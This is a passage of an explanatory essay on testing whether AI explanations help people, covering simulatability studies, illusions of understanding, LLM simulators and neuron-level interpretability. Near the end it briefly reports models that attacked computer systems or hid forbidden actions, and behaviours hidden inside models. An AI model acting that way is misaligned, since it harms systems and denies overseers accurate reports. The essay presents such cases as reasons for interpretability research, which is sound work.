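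A bank could apply all three to the loan formula. It could count the terms, ask volunteers to predict decisions about invented applicants, or see whether its own staff catch more mistaken refusals when they have the formula. Counting terms is by far the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure reflects interpretability, or that the type of model is interpretable. They also ask researchers to match the test to the claim, so a claim that an explanation helps doctors should be tested on doctors, or at least on people doing something similar.

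Few researchers seem to have followed this advice. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts in a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Suh and colleagues set aside 16 that were off topic and read the rest. They found that 128, or 0.7% of the original set, had tested their method on people. The other 109 used such terms but had not done any human testing.

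The real share is probably higher, because the search missed any paper that ran a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users, still a minority but far more than 0.7%.

Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many relied on students even though the explanations were meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants, "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

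### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

A developer who wants to simplify an explanation has to know what to cut. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using sets of if-then rules. The rules concerned the favourite foods or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation the system might have made, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong.

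Lage and colleagues varied the rule sets in three ways. They made them two, five or ten lines long, with two or five items in each conclusion. They introduced one, three or five new concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions. They also repeated conditions between two and five times across the rules.

New concepts slowed readers the most, adding about 20 seconds overall, or roughly six seconds for each extra concept. Greater length added about 10 seconds. Repetition added a few seconds at most, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Developers of rule-based models have put effort into keeping rules from overlapping, but this reduces repetition, the kind of complexity that slowed readers least.

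Defining a new concept also slowed readers down. The bank could tell applicants that "anyone with a debt above 10 loses 15 points for each missed payment". Or it could first define "heavily indebted" as having a debt above 10, and then say that heavily indebted applicants lose 15 points for each missed payment. In the experiments, readers answered about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written into the rule, as in the first version. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the separate definitions made the page harder to scan, and they leave open whether a familiar term would have helped.

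None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. In an earlier experiment on housing prices, however, longer explanations made a model harder to predict. The difference may come from the instructions, since Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed. They also kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. Readers who are in a hurry, or who would have failed those questions, might well make mistakes where these participants only slowed down.

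Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly followed their reading times, but this may not be good evidence that ratings are a simpler substitute for timing. The participants were online workers paid by the task, so a question that took longer earned them less per hour, and they may have disliked it for that reason.

### Testing readers by prediction

Reading time measures how much effort an explanation takes, but not what the reader has learned about the model. To test what the reader has learned, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two kinds of simulation. In *forward simulation*, the reader gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader also gets the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. Later researchers have mostly used a version of the second task that is easier to score, in which the reader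 gets an altered input and predicts what the model will do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests explanations of language models this way.

Suppose a reader has Ana's application and knows that the bank refused it. The bank explains that applicants lose 2 points for each unit of debt and 15 for each missed payment. The tester asks what would happen if her debt were 10. The reader calculates 50 − 20 − 15 = 15 and predicts a refusal. But at that debt the missed payment no longer counts, so the bank approves the loan.

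This reader understood the explanation but mispredicted the model because the explanation left out the debt threshold. A simulation test therefore checks faithfulness and understandability together. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. To find out whether a wrong prediction comes from the explanation or from the reader's misunderstanding of it, a tester can also ask the reader what the explanation implies. If the reader answers correctly but still mispredicts the model, the explanation is faulty.

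A good score is no easier to interpret than a bad one, because there are several ways to get one without understanding anything. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified four flaws in earlier studies:

- Some studies tested readers on the same inputs that they had explained. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so readers could copy the answer.
- Readers also learn from examples without explanations, and no earlier study had measured how well they did with those alone.
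- If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who knows the right answers will score 90% without knowing anything about the model.
- When readers may skip questions, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases gets a high score.

Their own test gives readers new inputs, makes them answer every question, and includes as many of the model's mistakes as of its successes. It then measures the improvement over unexplained examples:

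gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Some researchers normalise this gain to allow for how much room the baseline leaves for improvement.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, trained them, and collected 2,166 responses. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network would place a person's income above $50,000 from census data. Ten students took part again with a different dataset and a different kind of explanation.

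The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave five features with weights, and Anchors gave a rule. The prototype method used a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples. It showed the closest example and the features that made it similar. A "decision boundary" explanation changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped. The fifth kind combined the other four.

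In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the alterations changed the model's output.

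The first row below gives the students' average accuracy without explanations, in per cent. The other rows give the change in percentage points once they had explanations. The left half of the table groups the responses by type of data, and the right half groups the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
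| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. LIME helped with tabular data, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Even these gains are very uncertain in size, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for prototypes. The other intervals all include zero, but most also include gains of 10 points or more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether most of the explanations help.

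The gains may also be due to chance. The table contains 20 comparisons, and at a 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant when nothing has any effect. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but the students always answered first without explanations and then with them, so they also had a second look at the material. No group went through the material twice without explanations. A second look should raise scores if it has any effect, which makes the small gains in most of the table even more disappointing.

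One of the hard questions shows that a faithful explanation can be unhelpful. The network classified a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive, and the altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchors explained the original prediction with the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the network almost always classifies similar reviews containing it as positive. This told the students that the word was enough for a positive prediction, but they needed to know whether the prediction depended on it. The network classified the altered review as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct after the students had seen explanations of various kinds.

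The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. On text, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8, but improved accuracy there by only one point. A weak connection between ratings and accuracy is still possible, but a developer who chose between methods by asking people which they preferred would be relying on a connection that has not been shown.

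Other experiments have had better results. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about a model after working with it. Those who had seen explanations did better than those who had seen only the model's predictions or estimates of its uncertainty. They were also better at predicting the model's output, although the explanations didn't specifically tell them how. So explanations can teach people something about a model, but a developer can't assume that a particular kind will do so for a particular type of data.

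### What people want from an explanation

If ratings don't measure understanding, they may measure how closely an explanation resembles those people give each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things in everyday life. Miller argues that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that a model's experts are poor judges of what will help a layperson.

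One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. Ana might ask why the bank refused her when it approved applicant 3, who has the same debt and the same number of missed payments. The answer is income, because hers is 50 and applicant 3's is 80. If she asks about applicant 5, who has the same income as she does and more missed payments, the answer is debt, because applicant 5 owes only 8. Both answers are correct, but neither would answer the other question. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, notes that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, since the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases.

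People also *select* one or two causes from a possibly endless number, under the influence of various cognitive biases, and rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Finally, explanations are *social*. They are part of a conversation, and the explainer adapts them to what the listener already seems to believe.

An explanation that satisfies all of these preferences can still mislead its reader. Suppose Ana already suspects her missed payment was the problem. The bank writes, truthfully, that it would have approved her if she had paid on time. This answers her question with a single cause that she finds easy to believe. She concludes that paying on time is what counts, pays every bill on time for a year and borrows another 4. The bank refuses her again because 50 − 32 = 18.

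Miller's review is good evidence about what people ask for and accept in an explanation, but not about whether they can then predict the thing explained. When one person explains something to another, the listener can use shared knowledge to fill in much of what a short answer leaves out. Readers of an explanation of a model seldom have such knowledge and tend to guess instead.

### The illusion of understanding

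People overestimate how well they understand even everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote out step by step how four of these things worked, answered a question that required real understanding, and read an expert's account. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about, so the illusion could grow as answers become easier to get.

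Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, repeated the procedure with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They used SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Participants saw a table of loan requests in which coloured shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the predicted risk. In the online version, 107 people rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

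| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants got 2.66 of the 8 test questions right on average, where guessing would have given 1.86. Describing the model and taking the test hardly changed their confidence, but seeing their results did, and their final rating was lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanations. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much participants learned from them. But it does show that a reader's sense of understanding is poor evidence of actual understanding until someone has checked it.

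*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave different groups explanations that were correct to different degrees. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and at 55% correct, 37% did, although they were substantially worse at predicting the AI. The ratings fell as the explanations got worse, so they carry some information, but they correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) and only weakly with the ability to predict the AI (0.24 at most).

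This makes studies that collect only ratings hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at charts that explained a model, with and without accompanying AI-written text. The text raised their perceived understanding by about 0.35 points and their trust by about 0.26 points, but these ratings could have risen whether or not participants understood the model better. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) found that participants rated every capability of a system more highly when explanations accompanied its wrong answers to questions about images.

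People may read too much into explanations that are easy to understand. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people faithful explanations of simple, transparent models, then asked them about things the explanations covered and things they did not. Participants understood charts of feature importance and pictures of the model's decision regions best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Those who misread an explanation tended to be more confident than those who recognised its limits. The bank could correctly tell Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 59. She might infer that income was the most important factor in her refusal, but the statement does not cover which factor mattered most, and replacing her debt with the typical applicant's would have raised her score by more than doing the same with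 her income.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tried to correct such errors. Their interviews showed that giving people further explanations did not reliably remove a misreading, so they built a chatbot that first tells users what the current explanation can't show and why, then offers one that can. They then tested 316 people without the chatbot. Those who had practised with it beforehand answered 76.0% of questions about feature importance correctly, compared with 49.3% for those who had only the explanation.

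The improvement is large, but less impressive than the scores suggest. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so someone who chose that every time would have scored 60%. People who had used a version of the chatbot that only pointed out limits, without offering a second explanation, scored 61.5%, and some of them may have learned mainly to be cautious. People who had used the full chatbot scored clearly above 60%.

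### Language models as stand-in readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a program instead of people to read the explanations. Sun trains one model to predict another model's outputs from inputs with explanations inserted, trains a second to predict them from the inputs alone, and compares their scores. *ConSim* (2025) needs no training. It gives a large language model a description of the task and examples with the explained model's predictions and sometimes explanations, then has it predict that model's outputs for new inputs.

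The results depend heavily on the choice of simulator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five simulators of different strengths the same explanations, which came from language models trained to account for their own behaviour. The explanations helped the weak simulators and made the strong ones worse, because they were confident and specific but often wrong. A developer who had tested with only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked.

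Simulators can also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator the task and the names of the possible answers, but no examples or explanations. It predicted another model's outputs with over 70% accuracy on several datasets. That model got half of the test cases wrong, so always choosing the right answer would have given only 50%. To reach 70%, the simulator had to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Balancing the data, as Hase and Bansal did, is therefore not enough when the simulator and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

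Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. In one comparison, the task was to use biographies to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". The simulator scored 0.712 on average with either method. Explanations made the clearest difference on difficult tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators probably solve the task themselves when they can, but do not claim that the explanations go entirely unused.

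Poché and colleagues showed that an obvious remedy, hiding the names of the answers behind labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2", wrongly rewards explanations for revealing what the labels stand for. The simulator has to work this out from the examples and explanations. They invented an "explanation" that only reveals which profession belongs to which label, and it beat every real method they tried, although it contains no information about how the model classifies anyone. They recommend that every test of this kind include such a decoy, several different simulators and an extra share of the model's mistakes.

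These precautions don't address the difference between a simulator and a person. A language model can take in a hundred rules and a dozen new definitions at once, while Lage and colleagues' participants took about six seconds longer for each new concept. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested both people and language models. Testing both, even on a small sample, lets researchers check whether the explanations that help the simulator also help people.

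## Why not hand over the model's parameters?

No explanation can be more faithful to a model than its parameters and the formula that combines them, because a reader who has them can work out the model's output for any input. In the loan example, a reader using only the three multipliers would wrongly predict what would happen to Ana with a smaller debt, because the multipliers don't include the debt threshold. With all five numbers and the formula, the reader can predict the effect of every such change exactly.

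With so few numbers, a reader can also find patterns without scoring anyone. For example, rearranging the formula gives the income an applicant needs, which is the rule in the bank's replacement program. The formula also shows that missed payments suddenly start to count once the debt passes 10. This kind of analysis suits a credit officer better than an applicant, and the EU's highest court has ruled that sending someone a complex formula does not by itself explain a decision to them.

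### When exact numbers stop being readable

The loan formula is readable partly because it is short. Lipton's warning about unwieldy rule lists and deep trees also covers linear models with very many features. If a linear model has ten thousand features, each weight still has a simple meaning, which is how much the output changes when that feature rises by one and the others stay fixed. But nobody can keep ten thousand weights in mind, and explaining why two applicants got different scores would mean comparing ten thousand products of weight and feature value.

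The arrangement of the numbers matters too. Suppose the bank runs its loan model as a small neural network. A neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Two neurons are enough, as long as debts come in whole thousands and nobody has missed more than 100 payments:

neuron A = the larger of 0 and (11 − debt)

neuron B = the larger of 0 and (missed payments − 100 × neuron A)

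score = income − 2 × debt − 15 × neuron B

Ana's debt is 12, so neuron A is 0, neuron B is 1 and her score is 50 − 24 − 15 = 11, as before. Applicant 5 has a debt of 8 and two missed payments. Neuron A is then 3, which reduces neuron B to 0, so the missed payments do not lower the score.

The network gives everyone the same score as the original formula, but its parameters are harder to read. The 100 has nothing to do with lending, and any larger number would work just as well. The bank could also triple the two weights that feed neuron B and reduce the 15 to 5. No score would change, but the penalty for a missed payment would no longer appear among the parameters.

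To understand this network, a reader has to work out what each neuron does. Neuron B counts the missed payments of applicants with debts above 10, and neuron A switches it off for everyone else. A reader who suspected this could check by disabling each neuron in turn. Ana and applicant 9 would be approved if neuron B were disabled, and applicants 5 and 10 would be rejected if neuron A were.

A language model does similar arithmetic on a much larger scale. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, has about 32 billion parameters, and reading them at one per second would take a thousand years. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations result in the behaviour they see. Anyone with the parameters and enough computers can run the model on a given input and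 see the output. But a customer who types the same input into a website sees it too, and neither of them could have predicted it.

### The apartment-price experiments

Even when people can read the parameters, seeing them may not improve their decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 online participants used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of New York apartments.

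The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also had a model, and a fifth had none. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. All four groups saw the same predicted prices, because the researchers built two models of almost equal accuracy and chose apartments for which their rounded predictions agreed.

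After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average errors for ten typical apartments, which can be compared with an average selling price of $1.2 million:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the selling price |
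|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

Showing people the two-feature formula clearly helped them simulate the model, but those shown the eight-feature formula made the worst guesses of all. They could have calculated the answer from the formula, but most evidently didn't. One of the eight weights may also have confused them, because the model subtracted money for each additional room to correct for the overlap between the number of rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Lipton's point about large linear models therefore seems to apply to laypeople when a model has eight features, although the researchers singled out this group only after looking at the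 results.

Having a model made people's own estimates much more accurate, but seeing its formula did not improve them further. Participants who saw the formula of a two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than participants who had an eight-feature model with a hidden formula. In every group, people would have made smaller errors by copying the model's predictions.

### Catching the model's mistakes

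Copying is a bad idea when the model is badly wrong. The last apartment in the first experiment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than those who couldn't, and their estimates were roughly a tenth higher. The researchers had expected that seeing the formula would help people notice the error.

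A second experiment gave much the same results with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. In both experiments, people who saw the formula also made less accurate estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced too. People who had no model made the most accurate estimates for that apartment.

The third experiment was meant to measure more precisely how far people follow a model. An estimate close to the model's may mean that someone took its advice, or that they agreed with it from the start. The 1,000 participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and revised them afterwards. The researchers then calculated:

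weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, people who saw a formula were no worse at catching the overpriced apartments.

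Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed its inflated price and may have stuck near it. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was their own first estimate. The other is information overload. A formula adds detail to the screen, so people may overlook an odd floor plan. In the third experiment, however, they had already studied every apartment before the formula appeared.

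The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. It used only the two-feature model and warned half the participants when an apartment had an unusual layout. The average estimates for two overpriced apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, were:

| Apartment | Warning | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
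| 726 square feet | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, the formula raised the estimates by about $110,000 for both apartments, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With a warning, there was no significant difference, as we would expect if people with the formula had overlooked the layout. Another possibility is that seeing $350,000 for each of three bathrooms may make a high price look justified, which a warning would also counter. The researchers didn't record how participants reasoned, so the experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

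The results concern laypeople who spent a short time with a linear model of apartment prices. The researchers themselves could see from the parameters that the model valued extra bathrooms unreasonably highly, so they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. An expert looking for a model's weaknesses can therefore learn a lot from its parameters, even if the same numbers distract someone using it to value an apartment. For everyday users, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they request it.

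### Can parameters be translated into a mechanism?

Experts can't read billions of parameters either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to find out what each part of a large network does and describe it in words, as a reader can do for the two-neuron loan network.

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons were the wrong parts to describe. In 2023, Anthropic called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts packs unrelated ones together. To separate them, researchers trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the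 network's activations using a larger number of simpler components.

This approach has produced detailed accounts of particular answers, but they describe the network only indirectly, through the second model. Researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their diagrams of a model's internal steps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

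In 2026, several groups returned to the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations as compactly as the components of a sparse autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata went further and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to be stored in dog neurons. He points out that no later part of the network recovers the car information from them.

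Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

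Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to have several jobs have one job that grew. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations you include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

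*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) studies what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it is active, to a running total that later layers use. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper.

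Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three common objections to studying neurons:

- Neurons are said to mix unrelated concepts. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- Meanings are said to change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
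- Facts are said to be spread over too many neurons to read. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Descriptions of neurons need testing like any other explanation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

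Cammarata's colleagues have done some of this testing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with the judge's predictions of them. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind would have repaired. A merely plausible description would be unlikely to do that, but the descriptions still lose something, since 27% of the repairable damage remained. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

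### What remains unreadable

A reader who knows what every neuron does still has to work out what the neurons do together. For each token (a word or part of a word), Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of their model. This increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but a reader would still face 320 descriptions per layer for every token. Those descriptions would also leave out the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another and have their own parameters.

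The number of neurons to read also grows with the model. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Another commentator, testingthewaters (2026), adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished models.

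Some critics doubt that a full translation is possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may not compress into anything a person can grasp. The new findings about neurons weaken this argument by making it much more likely that people can understand the parts, but a short account of the whole would still have to leave most of the parts out.

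Two leading research teams no longer treat a complete translation as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. Jack Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now favours research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

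Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. He also gives two reasons for translating this activity that are unrelated to difficulty. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less about them. Anthropic has also had to investigate cases where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and such investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model at the time.

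Work of this kind needs only the relevant neurons. In the second part of their study (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in a model, and gave evidence that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge only hid it.

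## How much can example predictions tell?

The simplest way to describe a model's behaviour is to show some of it. Lakkaraju and colleagues list example predictions as one form of explanation, and the table of ten loan applicants is an explanation of this kind. Every row is true of the model because it records what the model did, but the table doesn't show what the model does with other applicants.

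Suppose a reader has the table and knows how the bank calculates scores, but doesn't know the cut-off. The highest refused score is Ana's 11 and the lowest approved score is applicant 10's 25, so the cut-off could be anywhere above 11 and up to 25. A new applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 15 and no missed payments scores 15. The bank would approve this person if the cut-off were 14 and refuse them if it were 20, but either cut-off would produce the same ten decisions in the table.

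A reader who doesn't know the formula has even less information. The rule "approve anyone with a debt of 10 or less, or an income of 70 or more" also matches all ten decisions, although it ignores missed payments. It would refuse someone with an income of 60, a debt of 12 and no missed payments, whom the bank would approve with a score of 36. More examples could expose the error, but there are too many possible applications to show them all. If each feature had only ten possible values, three features would give 1,000 possible applications and twenty would give 100 billion billion. So the choice of examples matters a great deal.

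### Typical cases and the cases they misrepresent

One option is to show prototypes, typical cases that each represent many others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone are rarely sufficient, partly because people over-generalise from them. If the bank showed only Ana and the typical applicant, a reader might conclude that any missed payment leads to a refusal. Showing Applicant 5, who missed two payments and got the loan, would correct this. Kim and colleagues propose adding "criticisms", data points that the prototypes represent poorly.

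Their method, MMD-critic, needs a measure of similarity, *k*, which is 1 for identical data points and close to 0 for very different ones. It compares the prototypes with the whole dataset using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average *k* between data points) − 2 × (average *k* between prototypes and data points) + (average *k* between prototypes)

A low value means that the prototypes are spread out much as the data are. The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many data points, and the last term counts against prototypes that resemble one another. The selection then works as follows:

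1. The user chooses how many prototypes and criticisms to show.
2. The program tries every data point as the first prototype and keeps the one that gives the lowest MMD². It adds further prototypes one at a time in the same way.
3. For each remaining data point, the program calculates its average similarity to the whole dataset and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. A large difference in either direction means that the prototypes cover that region too thinly or too heavily.
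4. The program selects the points with the largest differences as criticisms, with a bonus for variety so that they don't all show the same oddity.

Adding prototypes one at a time may miss the best combination, but for suitable similarity measures it achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on four people, who had to assign a new photograph of an animal to one of six groups, such as red foxes or kit foxes. Each person answered 18 questions after three for practice, and saw different selections of images from the groups:

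| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Prototypes | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

A few well-chosen images seem to have been more useful than a hundred or more per group. The evidence for criticisms is weaker, because results from four people can't establish a difference between 75% and 87.5%. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, also questioned the number of participants. In the published NIPS reviews (2016), one reviewer objected that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well, and another wanted a comparison with existing methods for finding outliers.

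A larger problem for our purposes is that MMD-critic describes the data rather than the model. Unless the similarity measure depends on the model, the program would select applicant 5 only because the applicant is unusual, not because the bank's decision was surprising. A survey, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), describes criticisms as cases that the model predicts badly, but MMD-critic doesn't select them that way.

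*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) used a model's behaviour to choose examples. Its prototypes were images that a classifier still got right after ten steps of alterations designed to fool it, and its criticisms were images that the classifier got wrong after one step. This selection scored 57.1 in a comparison of example sets. MMD-critic scored 53.2 with prototypes alone and 50.6 with prototypes and criticisms together. Criticisms therefore don't always help, and it may be better to choose them based on the model's behaviour.

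### Choosing examples to teach a reader

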